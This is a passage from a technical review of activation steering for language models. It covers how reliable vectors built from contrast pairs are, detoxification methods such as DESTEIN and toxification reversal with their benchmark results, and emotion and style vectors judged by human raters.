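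The choice of examples mattered even when the layout stayed the same. On sentiment, vectors made from different sets of pairs had very different effects, even with the same number of pairs and the same strength. A developer who gets a good result with five pairs can't assume that five others would work as well.

Papers on steering usually describe the formula for the vector in detail and say less about the text that goes into it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) proposes treating the text and the token positions where researchers read the hidden states as a separate variable. It holds the formula fixed, using standard ones such as the mean or PCA, and varies the text and positions. The capitalisation experiment is a small example of this, since it changed only the text of the pairs.

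### Inputs that move the wrong way

Other steering vectors show this volatility too. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied a closely related method, which adds the mean of the differences at a single layer. They tested it on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's opinions and dispositions.

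Earlier papers had mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each question. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each question they took

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the desired behaviour and $y_-$ the other one. They then varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of *m*. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

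Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, so the vector made the desired answer less likely for those questions. An average can hide this. If a vector adds 3 to *m* for half the questions and subtracts 1 for the other half, the average effect is +1.

Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the desired answer was A or B, and Yes or No, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter, but the vectors still worked better for one letter than the other. The model was easier to steer when the desired answer was B in a dataset on willingness to accept correction, and when it was A in one on self-awareness. Balancing the examples keeps an accidental feature out of the average difference, but doesn't guarantee that the vector will work equally well with and without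 that feature. For toxic rewriting, matching the punctuation within each pair would therefore be worthwhile but might not be enough.

Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors with one prompt and applied them with another, such as one where the user asks for the opposite behaviour. Steering was weaker on average, but it generally still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well under the original prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it would not otherwise show.

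Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were largely easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Tan and colleagues infer that the dataset matters more than the model. Both models may represent some behaviours in a way that no single vector can change.

### Why the examples disagree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the differences between hidden states. They used 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and the mean of 250 differences at layer 13. Krueger and Krasheninnikov co-wrote both this paper and the one by Brumley and colleagues, so the two papers are independent of Liu and colleagues but not of each other.

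They first tested whether better examples would help by building vectors from seven types of prompt. Each prompt contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five demonstrations of it, the final answer, or some combination of these. (The eighth combination, with none of the three, would make the positive and negative prompts identical.) The test prompts were always the same.

All seven types moved the answers in the desired direction on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. With every type, the answers to roughly a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, though this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

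Yet the vectors themselves were quite different. For vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types, the cosine of the angle between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Several nearly unrelated directions can apparently produce a similar average effect. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the paper, reports that the prompt types mostly succeeded on the same datasets, but that their effects on individual questions were only loosely related and sometimes opposed.

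Agreement among the differences did predict success. Steering was weak in datasets where the differences were scattered, but it had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way where each pair's difference pointed in roughly the same direction as the mean.

The two-dimensional example from the construction of the vector illustrates this. The differences (3, 1) and (1, 3) each have a length of 3.16, and their mean, (2, 2), has a length of 2.83. Little is lost in averaging. Now replace the second difference with (−3, 1). Both still have a length of 3.16, but their mean is (0, 1), with a length of only 1, because the larger components cancel. Dividing the average length of the differences by the length of their mean gives a convenient measure of disagreement:

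$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert}{\big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i\big\rVert}.$$

*R* has a minimum of 1, which it reaches when all differences point the same way. In the example it rises from 1.12 to 3.16. Braun found values near 2 for the datasets where steering worked best and above 4 for those where it worked worst. If all differences have the same length, their average cosine with the mean is 1/*R*. A value of 2 then corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5 and a value of 4 to 0.25, so even in the best datasets the difference for a typical pair points in a direction far from the vector's.

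The same measure helps to explain why a handful of pairs gives such erratic results. Suppose that each difference is the sum of a part that all pairs share and an accidental part, and that the accidental parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Averaging *n* pairs keeps the shared part and shrinks the accidental one, and the cosine between the average and the shared direction is

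$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (R^2-1)/n}}.$$

With five pairs, the vector's cosine with the shared direction would be 0.79 when *R* is 2 and 0.5 when *R* is 4. Two vectors from separate sets of five pairs would have a cosine with each other of about 0.63 when *R* is 2 and 0.25 when *R* is 4. With 150 pairs, the cosine with the shared direction rises to 0.99 and 0.95, respectively.

These assumptions are idealised, but the result is close to what Braun measured. He drew random subsets of pairs and compared the vector from each subset with one from 500 pairs. Most datasets needed about 100 pairs to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 and about 150 to reach 0.95. Braun and colleagues also report that vectors from 5 to 30 examples vary so widely that the variation hides differences between prompt types. Liu and colleagues' method uses five pairs. The exact numbers don't apply to in-context vectors, which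 use many layers and the principal direction, and pairs of toxic sentences and their rewrites may agree better with one another than pairs of multiple-choice answers do. Still, five pairs is a very small sample for estimating a direction in thousands of dimensions.

A stable vector does not necessarily steer well. When every prompt began with an instruction, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets, but these vectors steered no better than the others. The instruction is the same in every pair, so it adds the same thing to every difference and makes the differences agree, whether or not it helps with steering. High agreement is therefore more informative when the pairs are independent texts than when they share a long piece of wording.

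The other predictor was separability. Braun and colleagues projected the hidden states of the positive and negative examples onto the line between the two groups' averages, and measured separability with the discriminability index, which divides the gap between the averages by the spread within the groups. The groups formed separate clusters on this line in datasets where steering worked well, but overlapped in the others, so a shift that suited one example was too small or too large for the next.

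He also used two standard classification methods to look for other directions that might separate the groups, and found little overlap even in datasets where steering worked badly. But he fitted each classifier to 1,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each and then checked the overlap on the same 1,000. With more dimensions than points, some direction will almost always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random. Without a test on new examples, we can't tell from the small overlap whether the model represents these behaviours clearly and the mean just misses the right direction.

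Researchers can check agreement and separability with little compute before generating any text. With five contrast pairs, they can compute the ten cosines between the differences and discard the set if the cosines are low. It is unclear how well this would work for in-context vectors, because the evidence is correlations across multiple-choice datasets on one model from 2023.

### Choosing or weighting the examples

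If some pairs represent the behaviour better than others, finding them should help. Two papers from 2026 test this using different scores for the pairs and report different results.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) ranks examples by a membership score, which estimates whether the model saw an example during training. The idea is that examples from the model's own fine-tuning (the later training that shapes its behaviour) should reveal the directions that fine-tuning created. The top-ranked examples gave vectors about as good as those from random subsets of the same size on Tülu 3 8B, and worse ones on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Genesis Steering* attributes the difference to the pool of candidates, which can help only if it contains examples relevant to the model's fine-tuning. Random choice is a demanding baseline because a random subset tends to be varied, and variety makes accidental differences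 cancel out.

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, report better results from weighting examples by influence. An influence score estimates how the model's behaviour would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. They define the behaviour with prompts that have two possible continuations, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. For the concept of a giraffe, a sentence about seeing something elegant and tall through the window can end in "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". An example scores highly if extra weight on it would make the first ending more likely relative to the second. They compute a separate score for every layer and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. A temperature setting determines whether the weights are nearly equal or concentrated on a few examples.

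Their method rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state separately, so that the values for one kind of text resemble those for the other. It doesn't use the weights to compute an in-context vector. They built the detoxification version from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic internet comments and added the weights to two existing methods of this type, AcT and LinEAS. AcT calculates each layer's adjustment directly, while LinEAS learns the adjustments for all layers together.

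In the main toxicity comparison, another language model judged 34.4% of the outputs of unsteered Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to be toxic. LinEAS reduced this to 9.5% and weighted LinEAS to 1.8%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding figures were 26.8%, 10.1% and 5.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, was the same with or without the weights, at 52.0% for Gemma and 55.4% for Llama. On RealToxicityPrompts, where there was less toxicity to remove, the weights improved LinEAS by less than one percentage point on either model.

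The weights did more harm with AcT. They lowered toxicity on Llama from 25.7% to 17.7%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 51.7% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On concrete concepts such as "balloon" or "church", weighted AcT made the same model's text unusable, and the concept appeared no more often than without steering. This may be because concentrating the weights on a few examples has much the same effect as using fewer examples, which makes the estimate noisier.

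Some of the gain may also come from stronger steering. Examples with the highest influence are likely to be extreme, and steering away from them could produce a larger shift. Dixon and colleagues apply all methods at the same nominal strength and leave a comparison at equal text quality to future work, so it isn't clear whether the weights give a better direction or only a larger shift. They also show that influence ranks the examples differently from a score that takes much less compute, which projects each example onto an average difference between hidden states. But they don't test whether steering with that score would work as well.

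Their truthfulness experiment gives some evidence about how many examples such methods need. They built AcT from either 32 or 1,024 pairs of true and false answers and measured how much probability the steered model gave to the true ones. On Gemma, this probability rose from 0.336 without steering to 0.396 with 32 pairs and 0.400 with 1,024. Weighted AcT gained somewhat more from the larger set, rising from 0.459 to 0.482, while weighted LinEAS got slightly worse. Collecting more than a few dozen pairs of the same kind may therefore help little, even if the estimated direction continues to stabilize.

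## How far do example-derived vectors reduce toxic continuations?

Example-derived vectors have made toxic continuations much rarer, though most of the evidence comes from old or small models. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used 20 contrast pairs to steer GPT2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 57% to 6%. The text became less fluent, and the study graded the results with the same commercial classifier it had used to help choose the examples.

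### The two scores

In RealToxicityPrompts, a test by Gehman and colleagues, a model continues each prompt 25 times. The test has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or above.

Both scores depend only on the worst of the 25 continuations. A prompt with 24 continuations at 0.05 and one at 0.8 adds 0.8 to the first average and counts as a failure, although its mean score is 0.08. If each continuation independently had probability *p* of being toxic, a model would fail on a share $1-(1-p)^{25}$ of the prompts, which is about 40% when *p* = 0.02. A method therefore has to prevent almost every toxic continuation to get the toxicity probability near zero.

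The prompts are also more toxic than ordinary web text. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a random sample would have contained little toxic text.

RealToxicityPrompts provides a baseline from two other detoxification methods. Further training on non-toxic web text reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 88% to 59%. PPLM, which repeatedly adjusts the hidden states using a toxicity classifier, reduced it to 49% but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. A vector could need much less compute than either method.

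### Toxification reversal

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, start from the observation that a model writes more abuse after an opening such as "The following text is harmful:". They measure the shift that such an opening causes inside the model and then move the model the other way. For every new token, the method takes two passes:

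1. In the first pass, the model processes two copies of the text so far, one with a negative opening (toxic, negative and so on) and one with a positive opening (polite, positive and so on).
2. For each attention head, the method subtracts the output at the last token of the positive copy from that of the negative copy. The difference, $\Delta v = v_- - v_+$, is the "toxification direction".
3. In the second pass, the model processes the text without either opening, and the method subtracts a multiple of $\Delta v$ from each head's output at the last token.

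The update is

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \lambda_{\text{norm}}^{\,a}\,\lambda_{\text{sim}}^{\,b}\,\Delta v .$$

The factor $\lambda_{\text{norm}} = 1 + \lVert \Delta v\rVert$ is larger for heads that react more strongly to the openings. The factor $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is 1 plus the cosine between the head's current output and its output at the end of the negative opening, or 1 if that cosine is negative. The exponents *a* and *b* set the strength. The method then rescales each layer's outputs to their original total length, much as Hazra and colleagues do with hidden states.

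This is a borderline case of an example-derived vector. Its contrast pair is the same unfinished text with two different openings, so it needs no collected examples, and each vector applies to only one token.

On GPT2-large, toxification reversal reduced the toxicity probability from 38% to 18% for non-toxic prompts and from 84% to 63% for toxic ones. Perplexity rose by about 16% in both cases. Further training on non-toxic text achieved similar toxicity scores with higher perplexity. DExperts reduced the toxicity probability more, to 10% and 42%. It runs two additional models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, and favours tokens that are more likely under the non-toxic model.

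Leong and colleagues suspect DExperts' scores are too good. They graded all outputs with a classifier they had trained on RealToxicityPrompts, and the extra models in DExperts may have learned similar patterns. When they checked outputs by hand, they found that the classifier had missed toxicity more often in text from DExperts. They also had three graduate students compare DExperts with toxification reversal on 50 samples. The students judged toxification reversal less toxic in 19% of comparisons and DExperts less toxic in 9%, with ties in the rest. The sample is small and the students agreed only moderately, so this is weak evidence that the ranking is wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on a gap of a few points between methods that use a classifier and methods that don't.

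### Prefixes for each prompt

A fixed prefix about "toxic" text may not match the kind of abuse that a particular prompt provokes. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead builds prefixes from several continuations that the model generates for that prompt. For each continuation, the method prompts the same model to say whether the text contains each of six kinds of toxicity (such as threats, insults and profanity), and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The worst continuation for each kind becomes a negative prefix, and the least toxic continuation becomes the positive one.

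Each negative prefix gives its own vector. To merge the vectors, the method keeps only the largest entries of each. At every position, it picks the sign with the greater total and then takes the largest value with that sign. This prevents entries of opposite sign from cancelling, as they would in an average.

On toxic prompts, the method reduced GPT2-large's toxicity probability from 86% to 52%, compared with 63% for toxification reversal. But perplexity rose from 13.0 to 22.9, compared with 15.2 for reversal, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Part of the improvement may therefore come from stronger steering. In a separate test, simply summing the vectors reduced the toxicity probability to 25%, but perplexity reached 120.

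The six categories probably don't contribute much. The model's answers about its own text were 88% to 98% accurate for toxic prompts, but their correlation with the true labels was only 0.01 to 0.18. When few texts contain threats, a model can be accurate by answering "No" every time, without detecting any threats. Using the six most toxic continuations regardless of category gave a toxicity probability of 52.5%, almost the same as the 52.2% from using one per category. Using six random continuations gave 58.0%.

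Yi and colleagues also tested 526 questions designed to draw out toxic answers, including ones with harmless wording. Their example is the reply "Yes, this is common sense" to a question about whether disabled people are a burden on the world. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the method reduced the toxicity probability from 32% to 10%. However, Llama Guard, a safety classifier that processes the question and reply together, flagged 27.6% of the unsteered exchanges and 28.8% of the steered ones. The share of flagged exchanges fell from 50% to 34% for Vicuna 7B and from 58% to 53% for the version of Llama 2 7B without chat training. Yi and colleagues attribute the chat model's Llama Guard result to implicit toxicity that the classifier misses. A simpler explanation is that the vectors removed rude words more reliably than they changed what the chat model agreed to.

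### DESTEIN

Both of these methods compute their vectors while the model writes. DESTEIN computes one set beforehand and uses it for every prompt:

1. GPT2-large writes 10,000 texts without a prompt, and Perspective API selects the 500 most toxic.
2. GPT-4 rewrites each of them in a "non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner" with the same meaning.
3. A filter keeps only pairs whose halves are about equally likely as text, so that the vector encodes less of the difference in fluency.
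4. A general cue about toxic or non-toxic text goes in front of each half.
5. The model processes 20 random pairs, and the method averages the differences in each attention head's output.
6. For each head, a linear classifier called a probe learns to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text by the head's output. The probe trains on four fifths of the pairs, and its accuracy on the rest becomes the head's weight.

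While the model writes, each head's output *h* changes to

$$h + \alpha\, w\, z,$$

where *z* is the head's average difference, *w* its weight and $\alpha$ the steering strength, which Li and colleagues set to 0.38 for GPT2-large. For larger models they used 40 pairs and a strength of 0.3. Because those models rarely write abuse unprompted, they used 1,000 toxic ParaDetox sentences as prompts to provoke it.

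The main test used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts with GPT2-large:

| Method | What it adds | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.557 | 56.7% | 27.3 |
| DAPT | further training on non-toxic text | 0.378 | 26.1% | 46.9 |
| DisCup | a trained prompt | 0.300 | 20.8% | 51.9 |
| GeDi | a second model | 0.416 | 31.4% | 67.6 |
| Goodtriever | a searchable store of texts | 0.314 | 17.1% | 44.9 |
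| DExperts | two more models | 0.270 | 8.9% | 74.4 |
| Toxification reversal | a second pass per token | 0.360 | 23.5% | 40.7 |
| DESTEIN | a stored vector | 0.203 | 6.1% | 37.8 |

DESTEIN had the lowest toxicity and the smallest rise in perplexity. The share of distinct two-word sequences didn't fall, so its outputs weren't getting stuck in repetition like those from the strongest vectors that Brumley and colleagues built.

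The method also adds less time than two alternatives. Continuing 100 prompts took 14% longer than without steering, compared with 73% longer for toxification reversal and 246% longer for DExperts. The stored vector takes up 180 kilobytes.

Results on larger models were good but less uniform. On Llama 2 7B, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.539 to 0.296, while perplexity rose from 17.7 to 29.2. On Llama 2 13B, toxicity fell from 0.543 to 0.353, and perplexity rose only from 17.0 to 20.3. A lightweight form of further training lowered toxicity only to 0.473 at almost the same perplexity. The vectors were less effective on OPT 6.7B, an older Meta model. Its perplexity doubled, yet it still produced at least one toxic continuation for 66% of the toxic prompts, down from 90%.

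### How much of the lead is real?

The comparison with toxification reversal is not entirely fair. Leong and colleagues used exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 for their two scaling factors, but Li and colleagues ran the method with 2 and 2.5 on GPT2-large, and with 2 and 1.5 on larger models. Since the factors are never below 1, higher exponents mean stronger steering and probably more damage to fluency. On Llama 2 7B, reversal raised perplexity from 17.7 to 84.0 in Li and colleagues' tests, but from 8.3 to 10.5 in Yi and colleagues' tests, which used different prompts. DESTEIN's measured lead in fluency is therefore likely too large. Its lead in reducing toxicity should hold, because weaker settings would have removed less toxicity.

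The figures for DExperts conflict too. Li and colleagues found that its perplexity was nearly three times that of the unsteered model, but Leong and colleagues, who used the same base model, found it only 11% to 15% higher. The reason is unclear. If the lower figures are right, DESTEIN's main advantage over DExperts is speed, though it also reduces toxicity modestly more.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on 100 prompts. Removing the head weights raised expected maximum toxicity only from 0.203 to 0.207 and left the toxicity probability at 4%. This small effect is not surprising, since a probe that guesses has an accuracy of about 0.5 and a perfect one has 1, so even a head with no information about toxicity keeps about half the maximum weight.

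The source of the pairs mattered more. With pairs from ParaDetox instead of the model's own toxic texts, expected maximum toxicity was 0.327. But perplexity was also lower, at 32.1 instead of 39.4, which suggests that the ParaDetox vector was weaker. When Li and colleagues used the pairs from the model's own texts at a lower strength, perplexity was also 32.1 and expected maximum toxicity was 0.270. At equal perplexity, the advantage of using the model's own texts is therefore about half as large.

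The toxicity score was 0.307 with five example pairs and 0.209 with ten, and it did not improve consistently beyond 20. Five pairs, the number used in the original in-context vector method, were clearly too few here. A good toxicity score did not require the hundred or more pairs that Braun needed for a stable direction.

It is harder to tell whether the vector encodes toxicity itself. GPT-4 was told to write respectful and positive text, so its rewrites also differ from the originals in mood and presumably in style. The cues in front of the texts also differ in the same way in every pair. When Li and colleagues paired toxic texts with unrelated non-toxic ones, the toxicity probability was 7% instead of 4%, a difference of three prompts. Careful matching therefore seems to have little effect on the toxicity score. A vector that makes text more cheerful or moves it to safer topics could do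 well on this test without any specific effect on abuse.

Perspective API both selected the toxic texts for the vector and graded the output. If it wrongly flags a dialect or the mention of a minority, a bias that Gehman and colleagues acknowledge, such texts are more likely to be among the 500 toxic examples. The vector would then steer the model away from them, and the score would improve. Leong and colleagues suspect that DExperts has the same kind of advantage.

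A continuation with a low toxicity score can still be menacing. In one printed example, unsteered Llama 2 7B continued the prompt "We will kill you the next time" with another death threat, which scored 0.78. With DESTEIN it wrote "There will be a death sentence in the form of capital punishment", which scored 0.32 and so counts as non-toxic. As a second check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare outputs on 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred DESTEIN to DExperts 79% of the time, but the question combined toxicity with relevance to the prompt, so this result can't confirm the toxicity scores separately.

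These models all date from 2019 to 2023. The figures show that a small set of examples could suppress much of the abuse written by models that had learned to imitate web text. They are weak evidence about recent chat models, whose developers have already trained them not to write abuse.

### Steering only where the text turns toxic

DESTEIN raised perplexity on GPT2-large by 39% for both toxic and non-toxic prompts, although there was much less to correct for the non-toxic ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to adding the vector indiscriminately and suggest combining it with a toxicity classifier. Several later methods do something similar inside the model.

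Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at every steered layer to distinguish the hidden states of toxic texts from those of neutral ones. Its output for a token, a number *g* between 0 and 1, sets how much steering the token receives. If *T*(*h*) is the steered version of a hidden state *h*, the model continues with

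$$(1-g)\,h + g\,T(h).$$

A token that the classifier scores as harmless stays almost unchanged. The method (DSAS) works with any steering technique, so *T* can add an ordinary mean difference.

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also choose which numbers in a hidden state to change. They consider only numbers whose values reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples. At each step, they steer a number only if its current value is more typical of the toxic examples, assuming that the values in each group follow a normal distribution.

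The experiment used two small models from 2025, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B, with ten continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity score is the share of all continuations that a classifier rates as toxic. To compare methods with similar side effects, the experiment took the lowest toxicity each one reached while raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowering the probability of the correct answer on MMLU by at most 3%.

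| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The percentages look tiny next to those for GPT-2 because they count continuations instead of prompts. If all prompts carried the same risk, a rate of 0.48% would mean that about 11% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The true share should be lower, because toxic continuations tend to cluster on particular prompts.

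The limits on damage are weaker than they look, because Wikipedia sentences and exam questions contain little abuse and a method that steers only toxic text will barely affect them. Neither measure covers the steered continuations themselves, and a continuation that has broken down into nonsense would count as non-toxic. Reporting the best steering strength from a range also makes every method look slightly better than it would on new prompts. Still, the improvement from GAPS appears on both models, and also with CAST, a simpler method that turns steering fully on or off for each token.

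A different approach is to limit the number of steered tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, build their direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a hidden state into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They pick the features that are most active in toxic texts compared with neutral ones, combine the corresponding directions, and steer the opposite way. One of their two rules steers the tokens whose hidden states lie furthest towards toxicity. The other also takes recent tokens into account and steers token *t* with probability

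$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p\, e_t + \kappa_i\, \bar e_t,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $e_t$ measures how far the token falls short of a target level of harmlessness, and $\bar e_t$ is a running average of this shortfall. The constants $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ set the weight of each, and $p_0$ adjusts the overall share of steered tokens. A lasting drift towards abuse therefore triggers more steering than one isolated word.

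When few tokens were steered, the two rules for choosing them reduced toxicity two to three times as much as steering the same number of random tokens. Choosing tokens by rule also preserved fluency better. When Gemma 2 2B answered ordinary instructions, steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, steering a random half raised it to 30.2, and steering about half with the second rule raised it to 23.9. Except when very few tokens were steered, both rules also reduced toxicity more than a carefully worded safety instruction in the prompt. However, that instruction hardly affected perplexity, and the models in this comparison had no assistant training, so they may have been poor at following it.

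Newer studies have mostly replaced Perspective API with open classifiers. *GAPS* and *Right Token, Right Time* use versions of RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses a classifier from the ParaDetox team and adds another language model as a second judge. Researchers will still be able to run these classifiers after Perspective closes, but the scores aren't on the same scale as DESTEIN's. To find out whether the newer vectors remove more toxicity than DESTEIN, researchers would have to run both on the same model and score the output with the same classifier.

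## How well do vectors change the style of a text?

Vectors can make a model's text more cheerful, fearful or formal. The change is often modest at strengths that leave the text readable, and few studies check whether the meaning stays the same.

Style transfer, of which toxic rewriting is one form, has to reach the target style, keep the meaning and produce fluent text. Suppose a user wants a formal version of "gonna be late, the train's stuck again". "I will be late because the train has stopped again" meets all three requirements, but each can fail while the other two hold:

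- "I'm gonna be late because the train's stuck again" is fluent and keeps the meaning, but it isn't formal.
- "I regret to inform you that I am unable to attend" is formal and fluent, but now the writer isn't coming at all.
- "I shall be arriving of lateness, the train having again halted" is formal and keeps the meaning, but the grammar is broken.

Sentiment fits these requirements badly because turning a negative review into a positive one changes its claims. Many studies of style vectors also resemble toxic continuation more than rewriting, because the model answers a prompt in a chosen style and has no original text to preserve. These studies measure style and sometimes fluency, and their results may not carry over to rewriting.

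### Style vectors

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, compared two ways of building a vector for a style. The simpler one records the model's activations for many texts in the target style and averages them. It then subtracts the average for texts in the contrasting styles:

$$v_{\text{style}} = \bar a_{\text{target}} - \bar a_{\text{others}} .$$

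The vector for joy, for example, is the average for joyful texts minus the average for sad, angry and other texts. The texts don't have to come in pairs.

The alternative is to train the vectors. The model receives only a start-of-text marker and a random vector. An optimiser adjusts the vector for up to 400 rounds until the model writes a particular sentence. After repeating this for many sentences, Konen and colleagues subtract the average vector for the other styles from the average for the target style.

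Training vectors took about 150 hours on one graphics processor for each of the two larger datasets and produced fewer than 500 usable vectors per layer for each, all for sentences of at most 50 characters. Recording activations took at most eight hours per dataset and covered every text. The vectors from recorded activations also steered more strongly, and the trained ones were more likely to cause repetition, such as describing a fictional character as "sadly sadly sadly sadly".

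Konen and colleagues tested style vectors on Alpaca 7B, an early open assistant. Their data were 542,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp, 5,000 Reddit comments that express one of six emotions, and 18,395 sentences from Shakespeare with modern translations. They added the vectors at layers 18 to 20 and had the model answer 50 factual and 49 subjective prompts. On subjective prompts, automatic classifiers detected clear shifts in sentiment and emotion, and positive sentiment was easier to reach than negative. Answers to factual prompts hardly changed, since a question like "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" leaves little room for tone.

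For comparison, adding an instruction such as "Write the answer in a positive manner" to the prompt had almost no effect on sentiment but a much larger effect on emotion. This is a weak test of prompting because it used one fixed wording and a model from 2023. Newer assistants follow instructions about tone much better.

### What readers noticed

Much of the same team later tested whether people notice the change. For *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 people online as judges and kept the responses of 190, all of whom had English as their first language. They excluded people who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast.

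The texts came from an uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B, with vectors for six emotions added at every layer. The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Ten people judged the answers to each prompt. They rated every text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The average ratings for the intended emotion were:

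| Intended emotion | Unsteered | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |

Surprise didn't respond to steering. Its rating went from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength.

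Comprehensibility held up to a strength of about 0.15 and then declined at a rate that depended on the emotion. For disgust it was 5.83 without steering, 5.70 at 0.15, 4.66 at 0.25 and 2.77 at 0.35. For anger and fear it ended at about 4.1, while joy and sadness lost little. Diallo and colleagues therefore recommend a strength of about 0.15, but at that strength the intended emotion had risen by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. For fear, 0.25 looks like a better choice, since the emotion rose by 3.2 points while comprehensibility fell by 0.6. Increasing the strength also didn't always strengthen the emotion, as perceived anger was higher at 0.10 (1.97) than at 0.15.

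The vectors also brought in neighbouring emotions. At a strength of 0.25, texts steered towards anger scored 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust.

Diallo and colleagues tested whether a classifier could replace human judges by correlating its average score with the average human rating across the eight steering strengths. The correlation was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. The paper's abstract describes this mean as agreement about quality, but Diallo and colleagues calculated it from the emotion ratings. Each correlation also rests on only eight averages, and when both averages rise with steering strength, they will correlate highly even if the classifier and the judges rate individual texts differently. The classifier was poor at recognising anger. As steering towards anger increased, its anger score rose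 only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to above 0.5.

People disagreed about individual texts too. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single judge's reliability was 0.24–0.43 for the five emotions that responded to steering. Averaging ten judges' ratings raised it to 0.71–0.87. A developer who checks a few outputs without other judges could easily misjudge a vector's effect.

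The automatic comprehensibility scores came from the same language model that wrote the texts. They began to fall at about the same steering strength as the human ratings, which is encouraging, but the paper reports no correlation between the two.

Nobody rated whether the content stayed the same. In Diallo and colleagues' own examples, steering changes the facts as well as the phrasing, although they compare style to a filter that changes only the phrasing. In the unsteered answer about the 1980s, a family eats spaghetti and plays board games. When the answer is steered toward anger at a strength of 0.2, the children wear hand-me-downs and the mother can't afford a washing machine. Such changes are acceptable in an invented story but would be a serious error in a rewrite of someone's letter.

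### When the vector carries the subject

A vector can also add a topic from its examples to the text, a problem known as content leakage. Konen and colleagues gave their model a prompt about a family in 1980 and added a positive-sentiment vector made from Yelp reviews. The model described a day of "great food", with a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner.

To see why, treat the average hidden state for a group of texts as the sum of a style part *s* and a content part *c*. The vector is then

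$$v = (\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}) + (\bar c_{+} - \bar c_{-}).$$

The second bracket is zero only if both groups have the same average content. A toxic sentence and its polite rewrite have nearly the same content, but unrelated texts have to balance out across the whole collection. Both groups of Yelp reviews are about restaurants, but satisfied customers may write more about the food and dissatisfied ones more about the service, which would leave some content about food in the difference. Collecting more reviews wouldn't remove this imbalance.

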